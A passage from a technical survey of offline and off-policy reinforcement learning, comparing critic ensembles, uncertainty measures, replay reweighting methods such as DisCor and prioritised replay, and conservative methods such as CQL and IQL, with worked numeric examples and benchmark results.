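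Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 10, and their estimates rise by 2.0 and 2.1 for each unit by which the action moves in some direction. Three units away, they give 16 and 16.3, and the minimum is a confident 16. If the slopes were 2 and −2, the estimates would be 16 and 4, and the minimum would be 4. An and colleagues' second method, the Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), pushes the slopes apart by adding this penalty to the critics' loss:

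$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\sum_{i<j}\cos\!\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\right]$$

The cosine is 1 when two critics' gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. EDAC needed about a tenth as many critics as SAC-N.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) collects benchmark scores on nine offline datasets for simulated robots, where 100 marks expert performance. EDAC averages 92.9, SAC-N 83.5 and conservative Q-learning (CQL) 78.3. Most of EDAC's lead over SAC-N comes from one Hopper dataset, where EDAC scores 101.7 and SAC-N 40.8. Without that dataset, the lead is about three points.

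### Separate targets for separate critics

All these designs train every critic towards one shared target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that a shared pessimistic target can raise the final estimate instead of lowering it as intended.

Suppose the critics' estimates for two untried state-action pairs, F and G, have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose also that lowering a target computed from G by one unit raises every critic's estimate for F by 0.8. Subtracting one standard deviation from the value of G lowers the shared target by $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, which raises every critic's estimate for F by $0.8 \times 2.7 = 2.16$. Subtracting F's standard deviation of 1 then leaves its pessimistic value 1.16 above the estimate that training without pessimism would have given.

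Ghasemipour and colleagues instead let each critic bootstrap from itself and subtract the spread only afterwards, when the actor chooses an action:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a'), \qquad \text{the actor maximises } \bar Q(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

In the example, each critic's error at G now passes into its own estimate for F. If the errors at the two pairs are independent, the spread at F becomes $\sqrt{1^2 + 2.16^2} \approx 2.4$, and subtracting it lowers the value by 2.4. The spread is a standard deviation, which is never negative, so subtracting it can never raise a value.

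In 1,000 randomly generated toy problems, shared targets raised at least one estimate in 221. Those problems had random transitions and linear critics, so they show that the fault can occur, not how often it occurs in practice. The tests with neural networks are more telling. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged body has to cross a maze after learning from recordings of runs between other places, so it must combine pieces of different runs. The scores for the largest maze give the percentage of successful attempts. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns its values from recorded actions only, had been the best earlier method:

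| Dataset | CQL | IQL | 4 independent critics | 64 independent critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Agents with shared pessimistic targets failed on the maze tasks with both numbers of critics tested, although their code differed by only two lines from the successful version with independent targets. On simpler Gym datasets, four critics with a shared minimum did as well as four independent ones, but with 64 critics the shared version got worse on 7 of 12 datasets. EDAC's high scores on such datasets also show that shared targets can work there. Independence seems to matter most where the agent has to piece together behaviour that no single trajectory contains.

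Most of the maze results relied on a small CQL-style penalty as well as the ensemble, and Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned both this penalty and $\beta$ for each task. They found the penalty necessary when a dataset held only expert behaviour, because critics trained without poor actions have little basis for predicting the value of such actions. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of critics. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need less of both, but they failed on the mazes under most settings.

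### Newer measures of uncertainty

SAC-N takes the minimum of its critics' values separately for each action. Suppose one critic values a state's two actions at 10 and 4, and another values them at 4 and 10. For a policy that picks each action half the time, both critics predict an average of 7. SAC-N values both actions at 4, which neither critic does, so its average is 4.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the separate minima with a set of plausible value vectors, each holding one value per action, and use the vector that is worst for the current policy as a whole. Their method, ERSAC, works with several shapes of set. For an ellipsoid with centre $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the worst case has a simple form:

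$$\min_{q}\;\pi^\top q = \pi^\top\mu - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi}$$

The vector $\pi$ holds the policy's action probabilities, and $\Upsilon$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. This is the same spread penalty, applied to the policy's expected value instead of to each action. In the two-critic example, the differences cancel, so the penalty is zero and the value stays at 7.

ERSAC helped most when data were scarce. In LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, it scored 97 after learning from 1,000 transitions, compared with 69 for SAC-N. With 100,000 transitions, the scores were 104 and 98. SAC-N did slightly better on a machine-maintenance problem with a moderate amount of data. One version of ERSAC replaces the ensemble with a single network that outputs the mean and covariance directly, and it matched the ensemble version with less computation. ERSAC applies only to problems with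 a fixed list of actions, so it can't be used for continuous joint targets like the walking robot's.

A spread of 0.5 between critics may be large in one task and trivial in another. UNIQ, a method based on IQL, therefore rescales the spread among its state-value networks. It computes the Bellman mismatch on each transition in a held-out 20% of the dataset, then divides the spread by a high quantile of those mismatches. If the result is above 1 for a state, UNIQ treats that state as poorly covered and lowers its value estimate there.

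UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the nine datasets, ahead of IQL's 81.6 but well behind EDAC. Upadhyay labels UNIQ's scores "on best", which probably means the best checkpoint of each run, so the comparison with published scores may favour it. A more serious doubt comes from tests on four of the datasets with one random seed:

| Version of UNIQ | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method, three ensemble members | 59.4 |
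| One ensemble member | 59.1 |
| Five ensemble members | 47.2 |
| Three members, spread not rescaled | 45.2 |

The version that scored 59.1 has a single member, so it has no spread and cannot respond to uncertainty. Rescaling prevents the raw spread from doing harm, but these results give little reason to think that the spread helps. On one Hopper dataset, the full method switches off the spread penalty in its training targets, and a fixed penalty cut the score from 58.1 to 13.7. The calibration makes spreads comparable between tasks but guarantees nothing about an individual state. It also relies on Bellman mismatches, which can be small even when the values are badly wrong.

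Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, address the error that critics have in common. They start from algorithms that sample several possible next actions and build the target from the one the critics rate highest, a procedure that invites overestimation. CARE-VI ranks the candidates by the average of two critics minus a multiple of their disagreement. It also adds a fixed minimum uncertainty, so that two critics with nearly identical estimates never count as certain. A third critic then helps choose among the leading candidates and revalues the chosen action. The revised value cannot exceed the first two critics' average:

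$$V_{\text{cap}} = \min\left\{Q_{\text{eval}}(s',a^\star),\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_1(s',a^\star)+Q_2(s',a^\star)\big)\right\}$$

If the first two critics give 10 and 8, their average is 9. A third estimate of 6 lowers the value to 6, while a third estimate of 12 leaves it at 9. CARE-VI mixes only part of this correction into the target, uses less of it when the critics' estimates conflict, and stops using it after a set stage of training.

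The method had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of three algorithms and four simulated robots, with three random seeds each. On a four-legged robot, it raised TD3's return from 4,306 to 6,366. With the newer algorithm TD7 on the same robot, it beat the best competing method by less than 1%. Removing any one of its three main components reduced the return by between 4% and 5% on average.

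These results are stronger evidence for the design as a whole than for its treatment of shared error. In a toy test, Zou and colleagues deliberately made the first two critics overestimate one action and the third overestimate another, and revaluing the action kept the accumulated bias near zero. In the full algorithm, however, all three critics learn from the same buffer and targets, so they can overestimate the same action. If all three overrate a stride by 5, the cap does not correct the error, and a fixed minimum uncertainty covers it only if that minimum was set high enough in advance.

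### How well disagreement detects unfamiliar situations

If disagreement among critics is a reliable warning, it should be higher in an altered environment than in a familiar one. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the mass of a simulated four-legged body. The study compared the variance among the critics in 100 runs with familiar masses and in runs with new ones, and repeated the test after each of two rounds of further training on a wider range of masses.

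EDAC separated the two groups well after the first round but rarely after the second. DARL, another ensemble method, separated them only before the extra training began, and PBRL and RORL failed to separate them. All four methods were designed to handle uncertainty, so a method can use its ensemble to learn a good policy even if disagreement within the ensemble is not a reliable warning of error.

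Detection became more consistent when Danesh and colleagues trained the critics for it. They collected extra data in simulators with altered physics and added a loss that pushed each critic away from its own Bellman target on those data, while training it normally on the rest. This teaches the critics to differ on the kinds of change the designer thought to simulate, so the improved detection is weaker evidence about changes nobody anticipated.

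They also used the variance to decide whether a policy was ready to run on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal. They first collected data from ten short runs of the robot under a controller known to be safe. For a policy trained with simulated payload changes of up to 1 kg, the new critics' variance on this data was too high, so they rejected the policy. After training with changes of up to 3 kg, the policy passed the test and then completed every 60-second trial on three surfaces while carrying 3 kg. These trials don't show whether the rejected policy would have failed.

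Other evidence is mixed. *BCPPO* (2026), a method for learning under safety limits, includes an ensemble that predicts future costs instead of rewards. Disagreement among its members identified some actions at the edge of the allowed range and some randomly altered ones, but the paper concludes that disagreement is not a generally reliable estimator of prediction error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) likewise treats disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty that needs calibration before it can be read as a probability. Its ensemble predicts the next state, so it can detect a change in dynamics in a different way from a critic.

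When critics disagree, at least one is wrong, but their disagreement doesn't determine the correct value. If two critics value a stride at 12 and 4, the true value could be 3, 10 or 20. Using the lower estimate limits the damage if the stride is bad, but creates a lasting underestimate if its true value is 10. An online agent can instead add the spread between the critics to its estimates when it explores, so that it tries the uncertain stride. MAD-TD uses predicted transitions to estimate the outcome that the agent hasn't observed.

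### Learning from one dataset after another

Pessimism can cause forgetting when data arrive in stages. Suppose an agent first learns from recordings of a skilled runner and then from recordings of a clumsy one. A conservative method lowers the values of actions missing from the current dataset, which now include the skilled runner's. Gai and Wang (2024), in *Data-Incremental Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this "active forgetting", because the training objective itself lowers values that the agent had learned correctly.

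Their alternative is ensemble implicit Q-learning, which trains many state-value networks $V^j$ and uses the lowest in the target for $Q$:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_j V^j(s')$$

Before training, the minimum over many randomly initialised value networks is low. It stays low in states that no dataset covers, as long as updates elsewhere do not raise it, so those states do not inflate the targets. In states the agent has learned about, training has already raised the values, and there is no later penalty to lower them. The low starting point also lets the value networks follow the best recorded actions more closely than IQL safely can, which makes later, worse actions less likely to lower a good estimate.

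Gai and Wang tested the method on nine datasets in sequence for each of four simulated bodies: three from random behaviour, three from a moderately skilled policy, then three more from random behaviour. Every method also replayed some old data. The returns after the last dataset were:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble implicit Q-learning | 3,996 | 1,852 | 3,231 | 2,030 |
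| IQL | 1,422 | 328 | 2,692 | 1,493 |
| SAC-N | −475 | 248 | −2 | −1,545 |
| EDAC | −596 | 36 | −15 | −1,805 |

SAC-N and EDAC also never actively lower old values, yet they failed, so avoiding active forgetting was not enough. Gai and Wang attribute the failures partly to unstable training of the actor. Their method replayed about 75 stored trajectories and worked well with 30 to 100 value networks. To check whether the stored data alone explained its success, they restarted the networks before each dataset but kept the stored trajectories. The restarted agent did worse, so some of the benefit came from continuing to train the same networks.

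### When ensemble members learn from each other's data

The designs above use many critics with one actor. Another kind of ensemble contains several complete agents, each with its own policy, that take turns acting and share one replay buffer. Designers hope that different policies will explore more of the environment. With ten agents, however, each generates only a tenth of the data it trains on.

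*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro et al., 2024) compared the members of an ensemble with a single agent that had the same network size and the same total amount of data. The members did worse than the single agent in most of 55 Atari games and on three of four simulated robots. Letting all ten members vote on each action often made up for this. Earlier studies may have missed the problem because they usually reported only the combined policy.

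To isolate the cause, Lin and colleagues adapted the tandem experiment described earlier, letting the passive agent control 10% of the episodes. It still did much worse than the active agent, and the gap was about as large as the one between an ensemble member and a single agent. Games with a large gap in one comparison tended to have a large gap in the other. An ensemble member therefore seems to do worse for the same reason as the passive agent.

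A larger buffer helped on two of the simulated robots but not consistently on Atari. Using fewer members, or having them share network layers, improved the individual members but made them more alike, which reduced the benefit of voting. Lin and colleagues had more success by training each member to predict the other members' value functions as an extra task. With voting, this outperformed both a single agent and the ordinary ensemble.

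In a changing environment, different agents may also suit different periods. Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, combined five versions of deep Q-learning and tested them on 26 Atari games. Every 200,000 steps, they changed the scoring rule, the chance that the game would replace the agent's action with a random one, or both. Their controller gives each version a weight based on its recent training loss $L_i$, and acts on the weighted average of the values:

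$$w_i \propto \exp(-L_i/T), \qquad Q_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour the version with the lowest loss. The method also sends each stored transition mostly to versions with a low error on it, which is meant to avoid the curse of diversity. This routing is only loosely related to having each agent learn from its own actions, because the weighted average of all five versions chooses the action.

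The ensemble won 50.5% of comparisons against three alternatives and was the best method in 15 of the 26 games. But performance was similar when Jang and Kim replaced the weighting with a random choice of agent, so the diversity of the agents, or the way they divided the training data, may explain more of the gain than the weighting does. A low training loss is also a weak reason to trust a critic, as the two-state game showed.

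## Reweighting the data the critic learns from

The methods in this section mostly change how much each stored transition counts in the critic's loss and leave its targets unchanged, whereas an ensemble can make those targets more conservative.

A critic with limited capacity cannot fit every value, so the weighting determines where its errors fall. Suppose a robot's critic cannot distinguish flat ground from a gentle slope and gives both the same value, although the true value is 10 on the flat and 0 on the slope. If flat ground has a share $q$ of the weight in the loss, the squared error is lowest at an estimate of $10q$. A buffer with 99% flat ground gives 9.9, which is nearly right on the flat and badly wrong on the slope. Reducing the weight of flat ground to 10% would lower the estimate to 1 and move the large error to the flat. No weighting makes both values right. With a lookup table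 and plenty of data on both surfaces, the weights would affect only the speed of learning.

### Matching the policy's own experience

Importance weighting multiplies each transition's loss by the ratio

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\rho_{\mathcal D}(s,a)}$$

where $d^\pi$ is how often the current policy would visit the pair and $\rho_{\mathcal D}$ is how often the pair occurs in the buffer. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on data from the current policy.

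Reweighting can give the update a large variance. If slope transitions make up 1% of the stored data and the current policy spends 90% of its time on the slope, a slope transition gets a weight of $0.9/0.01 = 90$ and a flat one $0.1/0.99 \approx 0.1$. A batch of 256 contains only two or three slope transitions on average, and about 8% of batches contain none. Each slope transition counts as much as about 890 flat ones, so the update depends mostly on a handful of samples. The effective sample size, usually measured as $256/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, is about three transitions from the current policy. If the robot has never stood on the slope, the slope weight has a zero denominator and there are no slope transitions to reweight.

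Both frequencies are also unknown in practice. Likelihood-free importance weighting (LFIW, 2022) estimates their ratio using a second, smaller buffer of only recent experience. A network learns to tell the two buffers apart, and transitions that look recent get more weight.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foresight Distribution Adjustment for Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that even data perfectly matched to the current policy would be slightly out of date, because the critic's next update will change the policy, and the critic's errors will matter in the states the changed policy visits. In a small maze where they could run every policy, a critic trained on the next policy's distribution learned faster than one trained on the current policy's distribution or on the unweighted replay buffer.

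Their method, FoDA, predicts that distribution by multiplying the LFIW weight by $1 + \eta G_t$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment and

$$G_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t} r_j + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_0)$$

Let $V$ be the learned value of a state. Suppose a run started in a state with $V = 10$, has collected a reward of 6 and has reached a state with $V = 7$. The run is doing 3 better than expected ($6 + 7 - 10$), so the next policy will probably repeat those actions and visit this state more often. In the maze, the predicted distribution was closer to the next policy's real distribution than LFIW-style weighting would be, by 75% early in training and 48.6% late in training.

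Chen and colleagues then added FoDA to SAC and let the agents collect their own data. FoDA learned faster and reached higher returns than SAC and two other weighting methods on six DeepMind Control tasks, with smaller gains on Gym. Since FoDA contains LFIW, its better results than LFIW are good evidence that the extra term helps. But the prediction depends on $V$, so if $V$ is too high for a state, transitions leading to that state get extra weight.

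### DisCor: trusting reliable targets

Frequent visits do not help if the training target is wrong. DisCor, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore weights transitions by the reliability of their targets. Its derivation asks which weighting $p_k$ would bring the next critic $Q_k$ closest to the optimal values $Q^*$ in the states the policy visits:

$$\min_{p_k}\ \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_k}}\big[|Q_k - Q^*|\big], \qquad Q_k = \arg\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{p_k}\big[(Q - y_{k-1})^2\big]$$

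The target $y_{k-1}$ comes from the previous critic. After replacing the objective with an upper bound that is easier to minimise, they obtain

$$p_k(s,a) \propto \exp\big(-|Q_k - Q^*|\big)\;|Q_k - y_{k-1}|$$

The last factor gives more weight to transitions where the critic and its target disagree, and the exponential gives more weight to transitions whose estimated value will be close to correct after the update. Neither factor can be computed in advance, because $Q^*$ is unknown and $Q_k$ exists only once training with $p_k$ has finished.

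DisCor approximates them with a second network, $e$, which learns to predict the critic's error. Its own training target is

$$e(s,a) \leftarrow |Q(s,a) - y| + \gamma\, e(s',a')$$

This adds the current mismatch to the discounted error expected at the next step. Kumar and colleagues prove that the true error is eventually no larger than this sum plus a term that depends on how far recent policies were from optimal.

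For the mismatch that $Q_k$ will have, they substitute the smallest and largest mismatches from the previous round. These are the same for every transition, so they cancel when the weights are normalised. To avoid the high variance of raw importance ratios, they also choose a compromise between $p_k$ and the buffer's own distribution. A temperature $\tau$ controls the compromise, and the final weight is

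$$w(s,a) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[e(s',a')]}{\tau}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 2$, two transitions whose next-state errors are 0.5 and 5 get weights of $e^{-0.225} \approx 0.80$ and $e^{-2.25} \approx 0.11$, so the first counts about 7.6 times as much as the second. A transition that ends the episode has no next state, so its weight is 1. Learning therefore starts at the ends of episodes and works backwards as the later values become accurate. In the family of problems with $2^H$ states described earlier, the paper shows that with this weighting the number of rounds grows polynomially with $H$ instead of exponentially.

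The substitution removes the preference for large mismatches from DisCor's practical weight, which only down-weights transitions whose targets are estimated to be bad. The error network also bootstraps, so, like the critic, it can rely on estimates for actions missing from the buffer. In the two-state game described earlier, the buffer contains no jump, so no recorded mismatch trains the error estimate for jumping. If that estimate happens to be low, the move from A to B keeps nearly full weight and A keeps its inflated value. The agent has to try the jump before the error estimate can be trained on it, so DisCor is mainly suited to agents that can try new actions in the environment.

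### How DisCor performed

Kumar and colleagues first tested DisCor on small grid worlds, where they could compute the optimal values. It generally did better than ordinary replay. A version that used the true errors did better still, so DisCor's approximations reduce its performance.

The larger tests added DisCor to SAC and to a deep Q-network, with three or four random seeds each. The agents always collected their own data:

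| Test | Result with DisCor |
|---|---|
| Six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as hammering and inserting a peg | better final success or faster learning than SAC on most tasks |
| MT10, ten arm tasks learned together | success rate 50% higher than SAC's; progress on 7 tasks instead of 3 after 500,000 steps |
| MT50, fifty arm tasks learned together | kept improving where SAC stalled for millions of steps |
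| Three Atari games | usually faster learning and higher scores |
| Standard Gym robots | roughly level; better than SAC on Walker2d, worse on Ant |
| Gym robots with random noise added to the rewards | better final returns or faster learning |

Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), an article by DisCor's designers, reports that DisCor's average success rate on the six separate arm tasks was about 50% higher than SAC's. The gains were largest where rewards were noisy or the tasks were hard, and the standard Gym tasks left little room to improve, which fits the designers' explanation. DisCor needs little tuning because the temperature follows the average predicted error. However, it requires an error network for each critic, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it can only reweight data already in the buffer.

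### Prioritised replay and the largest errors

The best-known alternative comes close to doing the opposite. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, sample transition $i$ more often when its temporal-difference error $\delta_i$, the gap between the target and the current estimate, is large:

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

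The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every transition a nonzero chance of being sampled, and $\alpha = 0$ makes sampling uniform. A large error suggests that the critic can still learn from a transition. When a reward is rare, prioritising large errors concentrates updates on the few transitions that lead to it.

In the earlier example, two transitions have next-state errors of 0.5 and 5. If the critic's current estimates for both recorded pairs are exactly right, the temporal-difference errors are $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and come entirely from the bad targets. With $\alpha = 0.6$, prioritised replay samples the second transition about four times as often as the first, and each update makes a correct estimate wrong. DisCor would instead give the first transition 7.6 times as much weight as the second.

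Prioritised replay also uses importance weights, but they correct for its uneven sampling and so restore the buffer's distribution rather than the current policy's. A transition $i$ sampled with probability $P(i)$ from a buffer of $N$ transitions gets the weight $(N P(i))^{-\beta}$. Schaul and colleagues apply the full correction ($\beta = 1$) only at the end of training.

In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, prioritizing transitions by temporal-difference error improved a deep Q-network on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised its median score from 48% to 106% of human performance. With double Q-learning, the median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128%. The paper also warns that noisy rewards and bootstrapping errors can make the temporal-difference error misleading. To address the noise, *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) proposes setting priorities by explicit measures of uncertainty.

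Later tests were less favourable, and Kumar and colleagues found that prioritised replay performed poorly on the Meta-World arm tasks. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, looked for the reason in a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end. With a lookup table, prioritised sampling estimated the values of a fixed random policy better than uniform sampling did. With a neural network, the value error of the simplest version of prioritised sampling rose sharply early in training. They suggest that the network trained on the rewarded transition too often, which raised the values of nearby states too far. Those states then had large errors of their own, so prioritised sampling drew them more often too. Updating the target network less often reduced the spike, which supports this explanation.

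When the agent also had to choose its actions, no prioritised version consistently beat uniform sampling. Panahi and colleagues also tried priorities that average out random noise. These helped in noisy problems but did not beat uniform sampling in general, so noise is probably not the main problem with prioritisation.

### Protecting against an unknown shift

Importance weighting requires knowing which states the policy will visit. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) drop that requirement in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Covariate shift means that some inputs become more common while the correct answer for each input stays the same. $C$ is the largest ratio of any input's new frequency to its old frequency.

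Suppose there are two candidate value functions. The first is wrong by 0.05 everywhere. The second is exactly right on 99% of the training data and wrong by just under 0.5 on the rest. The first has a mean squared error of 0.0025 and the second has slightly less, so ordinary least squares picks the second. If a new policy then spends all its time in that last 1%, $C$ is 100 and the second candidate's mean squared error rises to almost 0.25. More data from the old distribution would not help, because the second candidate fits that distribution better.

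Disagreement-based regression compares candidates only where they differ substantially:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\max_{g}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold, not DisCor's temperature. With $\tau = 0.15$, the two candidates differ by enough to pass the threshold only in the 1% region. The first is clearly better there, so it wins. The second's slight advantage elsewhere doesn't count.

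If some candidate among a finite set $F$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, and $\tau = 3\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared error after the shift is at most

$$17\,\varepsilon^2 + O\!\left(\frac{C\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

For least squares, the first term can be as large as $C\varepsilon^2$, so the new guarantee is better in the worst case only when $C$ is above 17. The second term still grows with $C$. If the policy goes where the buffer has no data, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

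Amortila and colleagues use this regression in an existing offline algorithm. This reduces the part of the policy's shortfall caused by imperfect candidates from the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$ to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, a factor of ten when $C = 100$. They prove a similar result for an online algorithm. Both proofs make the strong assumption that every training target the algorithm might construct is close to some candidate. The method also appears to require too much computation to be practical, and the paper contains no experiments.

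### Drawing each batch from one part of the buffer

*Less is More* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) changes which transitions appear together in a batch. It addresses the link between a critic's estimate and the estimate inside its target. Suppose that, away from the data, both estimates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If they vary independently, the variance of the temporal-difference error is $9 + 0.81 \times 9 \approx 16.3$. If they are perfectly correlated, it is $(1-0.9)^2 \times 9 = 0.09$. Training can therefore lower its loss by tying the two estimates together, which is the kind of link that lets an error reinforce itself.

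The C4 method computes how sensitive the critic is at both ends of each transition, clusters transitions by those sensitivities, and draws each batch from a single cluster. Within a batch, this removes the part of the link between the two sensitivities that comes from differences between clusters. A penalty in the loss reduces the rest.

C4 samples clusters in proportion to their size, so every transition counts equally in the long run, and this is not reweighting in the usual sense. For a fixed critic, the ordinary loss gradient averaged over many batches is also unchanged. Any benefit must come from the penalty or from the order and noise of the updates. The proof about removing the link applies to single batches.

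Qiao and colleagues added C4 to methods that already limit the use of unsupported actions, and tested it on fixed datasets cut to 10,000 transitions, about 1% of their usual size. On 20 simulated-robot datasets, C4 averaged 75.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 57.2 for the next best method and 46.0 for CQL. It also scored highest on two sets of maze tasks but came second on robot-hand tasks, with 21.6 against 23.1. These are large gains for learning from scarce data, but they are little evidence of how well C4 would work for an agent whose buffer keeps changing, which would have to update its clusters as the critic and the data changed.

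### Tests on changing tasks

None of these experiments used a sequence of tasks:

| Method | What it emphasises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | large temporal-difference errors | online, one task at a time |
| DisCor | reliable targets | online, single tasks and up to 50 tasks learned together |
| FoDA | states the next policy will probably visit | online, one task at a time |
| Disagreement-based regression | inputs on which candidates differ | proofs for offline and online learning |
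| C4 | similar transitions in each batch | fixed datasets only |

DisCor's multi-task results come closest to continual learning, but the agent practised all the tasks together and received a label for the current one. It kept getting new data for every task, so the experiments did not test whether it would remember a task it had stopped practising.

Reweighting could also fail when the task changes. DisCor's weight depends on the estimated error at the next state, so a transition with an outdated reward keeps its full weight as long as the critic is accurate at that next state. Favouring recent experience, as LFIW and FoDA do, would reduce the influence of the old reward, but it would also reduce the weight of still-correct data from earlier tasks, which could make the critic forget those tasks.

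## Lowering or avoiding values the data do not support

Reweighting cannot help with an action that is missing from the buffer. Two methods developed for fixed datasets, where the agent can never try such an action, keep its estimated value out of the training targets. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) pushes the estimate down, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) never uses it. Both keep the agent close to recorded behaviour, which can hinder it once it starts to learn from new experience.

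### Conservative Q-learning

CQL adds a penalty to the usual temporal-difference loss. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s)}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here $y$ is the training target and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions, such as the current policy. The penalty lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$ and raises the values of recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If $b(a\mid s)$ is the share of the records in state $s$ that contain action $a$, then for a lookup table the loss is lowest at

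$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose a robot took a short stride in 90% of the records for some posture and a long stride in the other 10%, while its current policy chooses each stride half the time. Both strides have a target value of 10, and $\alpha=1$. The long stride's value becomes $10-(0.5/0.1-1)=6$, and the short stride's becomes $10-(0.5/0.9-1)\approx10.4$. The average value under the current policy falls from 10 to about 8.2, while the average over the recorded actions stays at 10.

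Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the critic's average value for the current policy is no higher than the true value. The critic can still overestimate individual actions, as it does the short stride here. As with ensemble pessimism, the shortfall accumulates through bootstrapping, so a shortfall of 1.78 in every state would add up to 178 with $\gamma=0.99$. In practice, the lower values push the actor back towards recorded actions, which reduces the mismatch.

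The proof assumes for simplicity that the data contain every action in each recorded state. For a missing action, $b$ is zero and the formula does not apply, because no recorded target counteracts the downward push. The most common version of CQL limits this effect by choosing $\mu$ in proportion to $e^{Q}$, so that the penalty acts mainly on the highest estimates. In the two-state game described earlier, stopping has a value of 1 and the untried jump has an estimate of 5, so the jump receives 98% of the downward push. Once its estimate has fallen to −3, it receives less than 2%. The agent now prefers to stop, and the target for state A is about 0.9, which is correct.

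To check the bound in practice, Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with the returns that policies achieved on three datasets for the one-legged Hopper. The table shows the predicted value minus the true one:

| Recorded behaviour | CQL | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately skilled | −7 | 885,000 |
| A mix of policies | −11 | 2,470 |
| Moderately skilled and expert | −43 | 24,050 |

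These results fit the finding that SAC-N, which relies on the minimum of an ensemble, needed up to 500 critics on Hopper.

CQL outperformed earlier methods by the most on data from several different policies. Trained on a mixture of random and expert Hopper data, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while no earlier method in the comparison scored above 11.1. With 1% of the data from an Atari agent's training, it scored about 14,000 points on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the next best method.

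### Implicit Q-learning

IQL leaves the jump's estimate at 5 but makes sure that nothing depends on it. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate state-value network $V$ alongside the critic:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

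Every action in these losses comes from the data. $L_V$ is an expectile loss, a squared error that can weight overestimates and underestimates differently. With $\tau=0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions. With $\tau=0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V(s)$ is too low as when it is too high, so $V(s)$ moves towards the value of the best recorded action.

Suppose two actions with values of 0 and 10 appear equally often in a state. At $\tau=0.9$, $V(s)$ satisfies $0.9\,(10-V)=0.1\,V$, so it is 9. If the better action makes up only a tenth of the records, $V(s)$ is 5 at the same $\tau$, and raising $\tau$ to 0.99 increases it to about 9.2. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best recorded action, but the training problem becomes harder.

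The separate network also prevents a poor action from receiving a high value just because it once happened to lead to a good state. This could occur if IQL applied the expectile directly to $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$. Instead, $L_Q$ averages over the outcomes of each action, and only $L_V$ gives more weight to higher values.

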